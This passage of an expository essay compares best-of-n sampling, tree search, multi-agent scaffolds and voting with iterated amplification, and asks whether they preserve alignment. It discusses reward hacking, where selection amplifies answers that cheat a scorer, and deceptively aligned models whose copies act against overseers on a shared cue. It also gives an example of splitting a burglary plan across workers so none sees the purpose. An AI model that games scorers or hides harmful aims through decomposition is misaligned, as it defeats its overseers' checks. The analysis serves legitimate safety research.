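On software repair, the judges achieved 78 per cent of the improvement that a perfect selector would have. The result on formal proofs was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.064).

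A judge can be much weaker than this suggests and still be useful. If a judge picks the better of two patches only 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote over 101 independent judgements would pick it about 98 per cent of the time. Independence is a strong assumption, though, because a judge with a fixed preference for longer patches will show the same preference each time it is asked.

Results also depend on what information the judge has. In another experiment, Sunkaraneni and colleagues kept a set of patches from Qwen3.6-27B fixed and changed only what the judge could read. When they gave the judge access to the code repository, the share of solved tasks rose from 67.0 to 69.6 per cent, and the share of the possible improvement that was recovered rose from 24 to 40 per cent. They also found that in some cases the judge favoured incorrect answers, and selection did worse than taking a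 single answer.

The main experiment comes closer to the original amplification step than most best-of-n sampling does, because it chooses patches without an external score and because comparing two patches is a smaller task than repairing a program. Even so, the gain soon levels off. Of the tasks the system still failed, 89 per cent had no correct patch among the eight, so better judging could not have solved them. Doubling the attempts to 16 raised the ceiling only from 79.0 to 79.2 per cent. Further progress would need a model that proposes better patches, for instance after training on the selected ones.

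### How far selection can shift a model's behaviour

Best-of-n sampling can return only something the model wrote, which limits how much harm a bad scorer can do. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, worked out the probability of each possible choice. Take an answer y, and assume that no two different answers get the same score. Let F be the probability that a single sample scores no higher than y, and G the probability that it scores strictly lower, so that F − G is the probability of y itself. The procedure returns y when all n samples score no higher than y and at least one of them is y:

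P(best-of-n returns y) = F^n − G^n.

Because F and G are at most 1, this is never more than n(F − G), so selection can make an answer at most n times as likely as it is in a single sample. Summing over answers, a flaw that appears in a fraction e of single samples appears in the chosen answer with probability at most n × e. For e = 0.0001 and n = 1,000, the limit is 10 per cent. If every flawed answer outscores every sound one, the actual figure is about 9.5 per cent, or about 950 times the single-sample rate. If flawed answers always score lowest, one is chosen only when all 1,000 samples are flawed, which effectively never happens.

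Researchers usually measure the overall shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each chosen answer, this takes the natural logarithm of how many times likelier the answer has become, and then averages over the chosen answers. The unit is the nat. For best-of-n sampling the divergence is at most

ln n − (n − 1)/n,

or 3.17 nats for n = 64, which corresponds to answers becoming about 24 times as likely on (geometric) average. Earlier papers treated this formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper limit. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. However many samples the program draws, the preferred output can only go from a half to a certainty, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69.

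A small divergence doesn't show that selection has preserved alignment, because divergence is an average. At n = 64, a rare, very harmful answer could become 64 times as common without changing the average much.

Increasing n also raises both the gain and the risk. A 95 per cent chance of finding an answer that appears once in 1,000 samples requires about 3,000 samples. At that number, a flaw that appears once in 10,000 samples could turn up in 26 per cent of chosen answers if answers with the flaw score well enough. Retrying until the tests pass, which Beirami and colleagues analyse as "rewind-and-repeat", has a similar effect. If a fraction w of attempts pass, every passing answer becomes 1/w times as likely, including answers that pass by cheating. For example, if one attempt in 100 passes, those cheating answers become 100 times as common.

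### Over-optimising an imperfect scorer

Because of these limits, accuracy can rise with n and then fall. Suppose a model gives a right answer 30 per cent of the time, and one answer in 1,000 is wrong but scores higher than any right answer. All other wrong answers score below the right ones. The chosen answer is right if the samples include at least one right answer and none of the high-scoring wrong ones.

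| Samples | Chance that the chosen answer is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 10 | 96% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% |

The scorer is as accurate at 5,000 samples as at ten, but a larger sample is more likely to include an answer that it scores too highly. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the item most. They proved that, under fairly general conditions, the true quality of the chosen answer changes direction at most once as n grows. If it rises and then falls, there is a single best n, but finding it requires some independent measure of true quality.

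The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) traces the discovery of this effect in best-of-n sampling to Gao and colleagues in 2023. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) show how large it can be. They drew up to 512 answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and used a reward model called OASST to choose among them. They then checked the choices against the known answers for GSM8K (school word problems), MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning tasks).

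| Problems | Reward model, best n | Reward model, n = 512 | Reward model with penalty, n = 512 | Penalty alone, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The proposed remedy is a penalty called caution. A second network learns to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. It predicts badly when an answer is unusual, and the program subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from the answer's score. The network learned only from answers to GSM8K problems, but the penalty also helped on the other two sets. On those sets, which were unlike the tasks the reward model was good at, picking the most typical answer worked better than picking the highest-scoring one. Using the penalty alone also beat every combination that included the reward model's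 score.

This experiment used a 3-billion-parameter model and a fairly weak scorer, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the strongest current systems. The general problem does, because no scorer that is merely accurate on average can rule it out. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved a limit that applies to any method of choosing, whatever its budget. In the worst case, the chosen answer falls short of the best achievable quality by at least

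¼ √(C × ε²),

where ε² is the scorer's average squared error on the model's ordinary answers, and C measures how rare good answers are. If good answers make up one sample in 10,000, C is 10,000. With a typical scoring error of just 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the possible shortfall is then a quarter of the whole scale. Such a small average error still leaves room for the scorer to be completely wrong about one answer in 10,000, and that may be the answer that matters.

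Huang and colleagues also designed a selection method that provably does not get worse as n grows, because it limits how far its choices can depart from the model's usual answers. Yu, Wu and Block consider it too conservative in practice, since it also excludes unusual answers that are better. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes another variant that in theory eliminates the decline as n grows, but notes that this variant may also be too conservative.

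All these remedies keep the chosen answer closer to what the model would ordinarily have said. This also helps preserve alignment if the model was already well behaved, but it gives up part of the gain. It is probably better for a scorer to be too strict than too generous. In training experiments with models of up to 4 billion parameters, *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) found that models exploited overly generous verifiers, while overly strict ones only weakened the training signal.

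### Scoring at every step

Tree search uses the scorer many times within one answer, so small preferences in its scoring can compound. Suppose a program writes an answer in ten blocks, drawing four candidates for each block and keeping the one with the highest score. It writes only as much text as four complete answers, but the tree has 4^10 paths, or about a million. Each choice can make a block up to four times as likely, so ten choices can make a whole answer up to about a million times as likely. For a flaw with probability 0.0001, this puts the upper limit on its probability after the search at about 100, which is almost useless because no probability can exceed 1.

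Choosing block by block can make a bad line of reasoning much more common, so this isn't only a quirk of the bound. Suppose the bad line requires ten successive wrong turns, each of which the model takes 40 per cent of the time. The model completes the sequence about once in 10,000 attempts. Now suppose the program samples four candidates for each block and the scorer always rates the wrong turn highest. At least one candidate contains the wrong turn 87 per cent of the time, so the program completes all ten in 25 per cent of answers. Best-of-four sampling of complete answers uses the same amount of text, but would complete the sequence at most 0.04 per cent of the time.

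Beirami and colleagues show that the limit on the divergence grows in proportion to the number of blocks. Here the limit is about 6.4 nats, roughly double that for best-of-64 sampling.

Yu, Li and Wang compared beam search with repeated sampling on mathematics problems, using two 7-billion-parameter models. They counted a problem as solved if any of the final answers was right. The table gives the advantage of search over sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH problems of increasing difficulty.

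| Scorer and number of final answers | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome value model, 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 |
| Outcome value model, 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 |
| Process reward model, 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 |
| Process reward model, 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 |

When the program could return only one answer, search was better at every level. With 32 answers, search was worse at every level, even though it tried eight candidate steps for every path it kept. The gap was generally larger on harder problems, where search should help most. In 77 to 89 per cent of the problems that search with the outcome value model failed to solve, depending on the model and the problem set, the scorer had discarded all the promising paths.

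This comparison is somewhat unfair to search. Repeated sampling got credit if any of the 32 answers was right, without a scorer having to pick it out, whereas a user generally wants one answer. But according to Joo and Klabjan, other recent studies also found that search guided by a process reward model can do worse than best-of-n sampling, which does have to choose one answer. In one of those studies, the gap grew as the search went deeper.

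Joo and Klabjan explain this by the behaviour of extreme values. They call an unfinished solution viable if some continuation of it reaches the right answer. If a viable step's true score is one standard deviation above the rest, and every score contains random error of one standard deviation, the highest of ten such errors averages about 1.5 standard deviations, and the highest of 100 about 2.5. The viable step will therefore usually score below the best-scoring of 100 non-viable ones. The errors are probably larger early in a solution, since the final answer is far away, and a beam search cannot recover a path after discarding it. Even if each choice kept a viable path 95 per cent of the time, ten successive choices would do so only 60 per cent of the time.

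Their remedy is to keep paths that score highly and also differ from each other, so that one kind of scoring error cannot eliminate them all. This improved search by 17 to 35 per cent on average without retraining.

### Why search worked in Go

In AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, search kept making the player stronger. The program learns two functions of the board. The move prior p predicts which move the program will eventually choose, and the value function v predicts who will win if the program plays both sides. To choose a move, the program runs 1,600 steps of Monte Carlo tree search. Each step follows a line of play, preferring moves that p rates as likely or that have led to good results so far. When the line reaches a new position, v estimates the winner, and the program uses that estimate to update the values of the moves that led there. The program then trains p to predict the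 result of the whole search, so the next search starts from better predictions.

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano identifies the search as the amplification scheme and (p, v) as the weak policy it improves. This is the strongest example we have by the test of gain, because the improvement continued over many rounds. A commenter asks how Christiano knows that the same search would not preserve alignment when pursuing a simple real-world goal. Another replies that the search maximises whatever objective it is given, and that sufficiently strong optimisation of an imperfect objective does not preserve alignment.

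On this view, the trouble comes from the objective, not the search. In Go the objective is exact because winning is all anyone wants from the program, whereas user satisfaction, for example, is only a proxy for what people want.

AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, uses Go to distinguish capability from alignment. A weak player who is trying to win is aligned but not very capable. A player that combined tree search with an arbitrary value function would be very good at reaching positions that function rates highly, but would not be trying to win. AlphaGo Zero could become slightly like this wherever its value function, v, overrates a bad position, because the search will favor moves that lead there. But the search also evaluates the positions that follow, which turn out worse than v predicted, and lowers the estimate. AlexMennen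 concludes that search in AlphaGo Zero improves alignment as well as capability.

That correction depends on something more reliable than v further down the tree, which in Go is the game's final result. In the comments on Christiano's post, one reader argues that this result keeps p from losing touch with reality. Another agrees that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general, and more likely to be stable. A third asks whether amplification is also grounded, because at some point there is no assistant left to consult. The reply is that this helps when people supply training data but not during amplification itself. A group of assistants who answer each other's questions badly gets no signal comparable to the result of a Go game, which even random play produces.

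Searches over a language model's reasoning usually lack this correction as well. The scorer stays fixed during the search, and nothing at the end of the mathematics problem shows whether the answer is correct. Some methods update the scorer using the results of earlier searches, but Joo and Klabjan note that these methods need further training and sometimes require the correct answers. Formal proof is the clearest exception, because a proof checker can establish whether each attempt is valid as definitively as the end of a game shows who won.

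Tree search thus preserves alignment best when it has an exact external objective, but it then fails the requirement about where the standard comes from. With a learned scorer, it still fails that requirement and also loses the exact objective that made it safe in Go. Best-of-n sampling with a small n and a trusted judge comes much closer to meeting both requirements.

### What the record of a choice contains

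An overseer can read every candidate that best-of-n sampling produces, along with its score, and can check the winning answer without reading the others. To find out why that answer won, the overseer has to look at the scorer. A proof checker applies published rules, unit tests are readable, and a majority vote produces a tally. But a reward model is a neural network that outputs only a number, such as 0.71 for the winner and 0.69 for the runner-up, with no explanation.

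By comparing winning and losing answers over many questions, an overseer might discover that a reward model gives higher scores to a certain format, a weakness that Yu, Wu and Block say is common. This reveals a general tendency, but it doesn't explain any particular choice. A model acting as judge can also write out its reasons, but as with any chain of thought, they may not be the reasons that determined the verdict.

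Tree search leaves a less informative record than best-of-n sampling, because most of its candidates are partial solutions. An overseer who reads a discarded first step and its low score still cannot tell whether that step would have led to the right answer. To find out, Yu, Li and Wang had to generate continuations of each partial solution, four on GSM8K and 16 on MATH.

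## Do multi-agent scaffolds qualify?

A multi-agent scaffold divides a question into parts, as H did in the 2018 algorithm, whereas best-of-n sampling and tree search put the same question to a model many times. One model splits the task, other models or copies of it work on the parts, and the first model combines the results. In form, this is closer to iterated amplification than a long chain of thought, best-of-n sampling or tree search is. It differs from the 2018 algorithm mainly in that a model does the splitting instead of H, and the workers can act in the world as well as answer questions.

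### A lead agent and its workers

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a feature that lets Claude, Anthropic's language model, research a topic. The feature consists of several agents, which are language models that use tools in a loop.

1. The lead agent thinks about the user's question and saves a plan outside its context, because the program cuts the context off at 200,000 tokens.
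2. The lead agent creates subagents. It gives each one an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and the limits of its task.
3. The subagents search at the same time, each in its own context. After each result, a subagent considers what is still missing and adjusts its next search.
4. The subagents report their findings to the lead agent, which combines them and either creates more subagents or stops.
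5. A separate agent adds the citations, and the user receives the finished report.

| | 2018 transcript | Anthropic's scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Who splits the question | H, or H' after learning from H | The lead model, guided by a prompt that people wrote |
| What a worker receives | One subquestion | A written brief |
| What a worker does | Answers in one call | Searches and reads over many calls, then reports |
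| When the next split happens | After each subanswer | After each batch of reports |
| How workers exchange information | Only through H | Only through the lead agent |
| Who combines the results | H or H' | The lead model |

The briefs need to be detailed. At first Anthropic let the lead agent give short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. A worker with its own context has only its brief to work from, so Ought's condition that subtasks be independently meaningful is a practical requirement as well as a safety one.

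Other scaffolds give the lead agent more to decide. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines an agent swarm as a system whose lead agent creates subagents during the task and chooses each one's role, model, tools and local context. In the 2018 algorithm, all the assistants were copies of X and differed only in the subquestion they received.

Scaffolds also differ in how well they keep the workers apart. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a strict design in which a model opens a new context for a subproblem, solves it there and returns only the answer. *ArcticSwarm* (2026) uses a looser design in which a lead agent can assign tasks and prepare the report, and up to 16 subagents do the rest. A subagent that finishes a task keeps the record of its work and becomes a reviewer, and the program can give subagents access to a shared message board. These arrangements may catch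 mistakes, but the reviewers aren't fresh copies, and a message board lets a persuasive error spread between workers without passing through the lead agent. Hubinger's "memetic selection" could arise this way.

The ability to act matters most when a worker makes a mistake. A worker that can delete files or send messages may do damage before the lead agent reads its report, whereas a copy of X could only return a wrong answer, which H might notice. Workers also take in material that nobody has checked, while the basic facts that H could look up in the 2018 experiments were always correct. Testers noticed that Anthropic's early agents consistently chose pages written to rank highly in search engines over more authoritative sources such as academic papers. Adding advice on source quality to the prompts helped.

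### Gains from splitting

On Anthropic's internal test of research questions, a system with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents did 90.2 per cent better than Claude Opus 4 alone. One task was to identify all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system split the task among subagents and found the answers, while the single agent ran slow, sequential searches and failed.

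This is a large gain, but it's unclear how much of it came from splitting the task. Compared with a chat, a single agent typically used about four times as many tokens, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, the number of tokens alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in results. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens to solve the problem. The test of gain doesn't require equal compute, so the scaffold passes it on this task. Anthropic also warns that such systems suit most coding tasks less well, because fewer parts of those tasks can be done in parallel.

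*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) separated the effect of splitting from that of the rest of the scaffold. The program stores the user's input as a variable in a programming environment and gives the main model only a few facts about it, such as its length and opening words. The main model writes code to read parts of the input. The code can also call a model on any part and store the reply, so a short loop can call a model separately on each entry in a list of 3,000.

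They varied how many levels of calls the program allowed. With none, the main model could write code but had to do all the interpreting itself. With one level, it could call other models, and with more levels those models could make their own calls. In the runs below, GPT-5 was the main model and the smaller GPT-5 mini answered the calls.

| Method | Questions about code | Search in 1,000 documents | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
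|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Code, no calls to other models | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| One level of calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Two levels | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

Scores are out of 100. In the first two columns, GPT-5 alone did badly partly because some or all of the inputs were too long for it to read. Giving it access to the input through code solved that problem, and calls to other models added little. OOLONG requires the model to classify almost every entry in a long list by meaning and then aggregate the results, and OOLONG-Pairs requires it to consider almost every pair of entries. On these tasks, the calls themselves raised the scores considerably. Models that could not make calls fell back on searching for keywords.

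The improvement from one to three levels on OOLONG-Pairs resembles what Christiano hoped for, since each further level of splitting helped. But the set has only 20 questions, and with a weaker main model, Qwen3-Coder, the OOLONG score fell from 48 with one level to 26 with two. Zhang and colleagues attribute such declines to mistakes in the code the model wrote, which deeper recursion passed on to the calls below. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeated the core experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, reports redundant calls, malformed output and a surge in token use, apparently from deeper recursion.

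How the model splits a problem also matters a good deal. On LongCoT-mini, a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7 per cent alone and 50.6 per cent in the scaffold. Adding hints about how to split the problems raised this to 65.6 per cent.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 alone | Scaffold | Scaffold with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0% | 5.6% | 32.0% |
| Chemistry | 37.0% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
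| Computer science | 40.4% | 11.0% | 46.0% |
| Logic | 53.6% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
| Chess | 36.6% | 93.0% | 99.0% |

The scaffold made GPT-5.2 much worse at mathematics and computer science without hints, but with hints it beat the model alone in every subject. The 2018 experiments could not show whether people are able to decompose real tasks, and this result is modest evidence that human advice on decomposition is useful to a strong model. The evidence is modest because each LongCoT-mini problem consists of subproblems that depend on each other, so a good split exists by design, whereas a task like designing a transit system has no ready-made parts.

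### Christiano's case for agents with legible parts

In 2023 Christiano argued that agents built from language models are an unusually safe way to make powerful AI if people can understand both the tasks their parts do and the results those parts exchange. He was comparing systems of equal capability, one with a smaller model in a better scaffold and the other with a larger model that does more of the work internally.

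He argues in part that such an agent pursues a goal by taking individual steps that a person would rate highly, given that person's understanding of the goal, so the model's sense of what people would do affects every step. An agent trying to raise money for a charity, for instance, should drop a plan to deceive donors by the time it has to write the deceptive letter. Nobody has to turn the goal into a number that the agent could learn to exploit.

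Christiano also expected weaker models to be safer components. He thought a less complex model was much less likely to be deceptively aligned, that is, to behave well during training only because that serves some other aim. If a scaffold makes a weaker model sufficient for a job, developers don't need a stronger, riskier one. Splitting the work also makes it easier to tell what the system is doing and gives people more places to intervene.

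Christiano regarded such agents as a continuation of his own proposals. He pointed to a post from early 2015 that describes them in essentially the form he still found most plausible. He also cited his 2016 account of ALBA, a forerunner of iterated amplification, in which models solve harder problems through chains of thought and task decomposition. So Christiano, who proposed iterated amplification, saw scaffolds as a way to carry out the amplification step, but he still wanted developers to train a model on the improved results afterwards.

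He thought the claim had little relevance to systems that developers train end to end on how well the whole system completes the task. He also excluded systems whose individual calls are only small parts of a larger computation.

A commenter expected those exceptions to become typical. He knew of no natural task on which handing a subproblem to a separate process worked better than a good prompt. He predicted that the fastest way to build capable agents would be more end-to-end reinforcement learning in complicated environments, which would produce agents that are hard to audit. Christiano replied that end-to-end training would probably make at most a marginal difference, less than training on human ratings does. He offered to bet that the gaps between a model's snap judgements, its chains of thought and its use of tools would keep widening.

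Both were partly wrong. The OOLONG results are the kind of example the commenter was looking for, and scaffolds have not disappeared. But outcome-based reinforcement learning has made much more than a marginal difference, because it produced the reasoning models that now serve as lead agents and workers. Developers have also begun to apply reinforcement learning to the splitting itself.

### Training the lead agent

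The clearest public case of training a model to coordinate agents is Kimi, a family of models from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.5 to direct up to 100 subagents over as many as 1,500 coordinated steps. For K2.6, it reported 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. Nobody has independently reproduced the company's figures. Public documents don't show whether OpenAI and Anthropic train the coordination between agents in Codex and Claude Code, their coding products that run agents in parallel. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Chenchen Zhang, 2026) surveys this kind of training up to May 2026.

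Researchers have trained individual parts of this coordination. Zhang's survey divides it into five decisions: when to create a subagent, which subagent to give a task to, how to communicate, how to combine the results and when to stop. Some methods reward how well the task is split or how much time is saved by working in parallel. None of the work in the survey explicitly trains the decision to stop.

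Researchers often train only the lead model and leave the workers unchanged. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) describes AgentFlow, which trains its planner but not its tool user, its verifier or the model that writes the solution. Another system trains a model to plan searches. Its reward combines the success of the final answer with another model's rating of the plan, and subtracts a penalty for planning too much.

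Anthropic studied how skilled people do research and put their strategies into its agents' prompts, including how to break up a difficult question and judge a source. When testers disliked the agents' choice of sources, the company changed the instructions. A lead agent that follows such prompts passes this test fairly well because its method of splitting tasks comes largely from people, although earlier reward-based training of the underlying model also affects how it follows the prompts. If a lead agent instead learns to split tasks by being rewarded for successful results, its method comes from the reward, though the final answer may look the same to the user.

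One experiment by Zhang and colleagues is closer to the training of H'. They collected 1,000 filtered records of the large Qwen3-Coder model acting as the main model in their scaffold, and trained the much smaller Qwen3-8B to imitate them. Qwen3-8B's scores on the four tasks rose by a median of 28.3 per cent. They trained it only for the main model's role because they thought answering a subquestion takes roughly the same skills as ordinary reasoning. Unlike H', which learned from the overseer, Qwen3-8B learned from another model.

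Leaving the workers unchanged probably helps keep the scaffold legible, because the lead model can't instruct them in a private language they never learned. It could still discover odd phrases that happen to get better work out of them. If a developer trained the lead agent and the workers together, both could drift from ordinary language, and the commenter's prediction would be more likely to hold.

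### Aligned workers in an unaligned whole

Legible instructions don't guarantee that the whole system does what people want. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to amplification, arguing that a system of aligned parts need not be aligned. He adapted the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a person who knows no Chinese but follows rules for manipulating symbols to produce replies in Chinese. Yudkowsky held that the system as a whole could understand Chinese even if the person didn't. The person couldn't make the system order the food they like, because they wouldn't know which symbols were about food.

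In Yudkowsky's main example, a large group of workers who each live for one day must together invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that draws on second derivatives. The workers start out knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening. Yudkowsky could not see how they would manage this unless they were carrying out, step by step, a more intelligent program that none of them understood. Their good character would then have no influence on the result. Even if each worker could refuse to carry out a step, they would not know which ones to refuse, because they could not tell whether the system was using the method for good or ill.

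Yudkowsky also described how this could go wrong without anyone intending harm. The workers might together carry out a search for whatever wins their approval. That search could be much more capable than any one of them and might find ways to manipulate them.

Christiano agreed that aligned workers can carry out an unaligned optimisation, and that this would defeat the purpose. But he denied relying on the principle that aligned parts make an aligned whole. He thought a system becomes unaligned because something in it optimises for the wrong thing. He planned to start with weak agents that do no such optimisation, combine them in a way that makes them more capable without introducing it, and repeat. He thought his real disagreement with Yudkowsky was about how far intellectual work can be decomposed, and he hoped to settle this with experiments on simple tasks.

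His reply shifts the question from the workers to how they are combined. Searching for outputs that a scorer rates highly adds optimisation, and a lead agent may also add it if it has learned from rewards which instructions produce high scores.

Yudkowsky's example also changes with current models, because each copy of a strong model already knows calculus. A copy might still not know what its work is for. Suppose one worker finds out when a building is empty, a second identifies its alarm system and a third looks up how to disable that system for maintenance. Each request could seem reasonable, and none of the workers would know that they were helping to plan a burglary.

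In this example the lead agent does have this information, because it wrote the briefs. With a single layer of workers, the alignment of the whole system depends heavily on the lead agent, which some developers now train on results. With more layers, there may be no agent that has all of the information. A lead agent that directs 300 subagents will mostly read their reports, not the work behind them.

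Anthropic's test and the experiments on recursive language models measured how well the systems did their tasks, so they can't settle whether scaffolds preserve alignment. Christiano's reasons for optimism apply best to a scaffold with a few workers, a prompted lead agent and briefs that state the purpose of the task. A large swarm with a lead agent trained on outcomes is much closer to what Yudkowsky described.

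### Error rates and voting

Workers with good intentions still make mistakes, and a long task gives them more chances to make one. If each step has a 1 per cent error rate and every step has to be right, a 1,000-step task succeeds with probability 0.99^1000, or about 0.004 per cent.

Christiano foresaw that combining many weak decisions into a stronger one can make the result less reliable, because a single bad decision may spoil it. He therefore treated reliability amplification, which combines several copies of an agent into one that fails less often, as a separate task from making the agent more capable. The simplest method is to have several copies vote on each step.

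With three independent copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two copies are wrong, which has probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 per cent. This assumes the worst case, in which copies that make a mistake all make the same one. Tripling the number of calls therefore raises the chance of completing 1,000 steps from almost nothing to 74 per cent.

The weak point of voting is the assumption that copies make errors independently. Suppose each copy errs on one step in 100, and one in ten of those errors is common to all copies. Every copy then gives the same wrong answer on one step in 1,000, and a vote can't correct those steps, however many copies take part.

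| Method at each step | Error rate per step | Chance that all 1,000 steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| One call | 1% | 0.004% |
| Majority of three, independent errors | 0.03% | 74% |
| Majority of three, one error in ten shared | 0.12% | 29% |
| Any number of votes, one error in ten shared | At least 0.1% | At most 37% |

Copies of one model are likely to share some errors because they share their training. This is a bigger problem for alignment than for arithmetic. If a model has learned to act against its overseer whenever a certain cue appears, all its copies will do the same, and their vote will be unanimous. Different models might disagree more often, but they may have been trained on much of the same text.

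The calculation is also too pessimistic for many tasks. Anthropic's subagents work in parallel, and if one misses a board member, the other names on the list are still right. Voting helps most on tasks where every step depends on the one before it.

### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested how far voting can go on such a task, the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier tests, language models that worked through the puzzle on their own went wrong after a few hundred moves at most.

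Meyerson and colleagues gave every move to a fresh call. The prompt contained the overall strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model had to return the next move and the new position. For each move, the program kept drawing replies until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If a single reply is right with probability p and all the wrong replies agree with each other, the right answer wins with probability

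1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

For p = 0.99 and a lead of three votes, about one move in 970,000 goes wrong, which would give a 34 per cent chance of solving the whole puzzle. A lead of four votes would raise that to 99 per cent. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks need just a few more votes per step than moderately long ones.

This works only because the steps are so small. If each call had to make m moves in a row, its replies would rarely match, and the total cost at a given lead would rise by a factor of 1/p^(m−1), according to the formula Meyerson and colleagues derive. For p = 0.99, the factor is about 2.7 with 100 moves per call and about 23,000 with 1,000. So decomposition makes each call easier and voting affordable.

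The full puzzle run used GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model that does not write a long chain of thought before answering. The model got roughly one move in 1,000 wrong, so a lead of three votes was enough. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

In a preliminary test on 10,000 moves, two independent runs never made an error on the same move. But in the full run, if the program accepted very long replies and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two replies were both wrong on many more moves than expected from independent errors. About one in ten of the replies longer than 700 tokens was wrong. The program therefore discarded long or malformed replies before counting votes, which removed some of the shared errors, though one move still took 18 rounds to decide.

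This is strong evidence for reliability amplification, but much weaker evidence that models can decompose tasks themselves. Meyerson and colleagues chose the steps and wrote the strategy into every prompt, so the models only had to carry it out. They distinguish executing a plan from having the insight to devise one, and say that their study covers only execution. They also tried a version in which models split the task, vote on the split, solve the parts and vote on how to combine them, and they call its results on multiplying large numbers promising.

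Puzzle moves can be compared by exact match, but for most other answers a person or a model has to judge whether two of them agree. A model judge can make its own errors, and the copies may share those errors too.

Meyerson and colleagues suggest that very small steps could make AI safer. A call given only one step has little scope to plan anything, developers can restrict and audit it, and small models may be good enough for most of the work. Christiano gave similar reasons in 2023. Yudkowsky's objection also applies here, because a worker with too little context to plan harm can't notice it either. Voting makes a system follow its instructions more reliably, whether or not they are good. The calls in the Hanoi experiment would have followed a different strategy just as faithfully if the researchers had put one in the prompt.

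### Following the work from brief to answer

A scaffold can leave a fuller record than the 2018 transcript. The program can store each worker's searches, tool calls and written reasoning as well as the briefs and reports. In a recursive language model, the code specifies which part of the input each call received. An overseer who doubts a report can also give the same brief to a fresh copy of the worker.

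These records still take effort to use. Users told Anthropic that its agents were failing to find obvious information, and the company could not tell why until it started recording every stage of their work. Agents may take different routes to an answer even from the same prompt, so a reader can't check one run simply by comparing it with another. Small changes to the lead agent also altered the subagents' behaviour in ways that Anthropic could not predict.

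A prompted scaffold with separate contexts therefore comes closer to passing the inspectability test than the other methods, at least while it has few enough steps for a person to read. At 4,000 steps, an overseer would probably need other models to do most of the reading.

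## What happens when the improved answers are used for training

Thinking longer or sampling more can give a model a better answer, but it doesn't make the model better at the next question, because its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, don't change. Developers who use these methods only at deployment are amplifying the model without iterating. Developers now routinely train models on the better answers too, but they usually don't judge answers the way iterated amplification does.

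### Expert iteration: the same loop with a score

The closest relative of iterated amplification is expert iteration. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced it for Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges. A slow tree search acts as the expert and a fast neural network as its apprentice.

1. The apprentice plays against itself, and the program collects positions from these games.
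2. The expert searches for a good move in each position.
3. The apprentice learns to predict the expert's choice from the position alone.
4. The expert uses the apprentice's predictions to guide its next searches.

In an early test, the apprentice learned from a search that ran 10,000 simulations per move. It came to play about as well as the search, winning 87 of 162 games against it. A search guided by the apprentice then won 97 per cent of its games against the unguided search. Running the apprentice halved the search's speed, but doubling the unguided search's simulations instead would have raised its win rate to only 56 per cent.

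The apprentice learns the expert's preferences between moves without the search behind them, just as X in the 2018 algorithm learns the composite's answer without the subquestions. Christiano and colleagues named the lack of an external objective in their method as the key difference between the two. In Hex, simulated games end in a win or a loss, so the rules of the game determine which moves are good.

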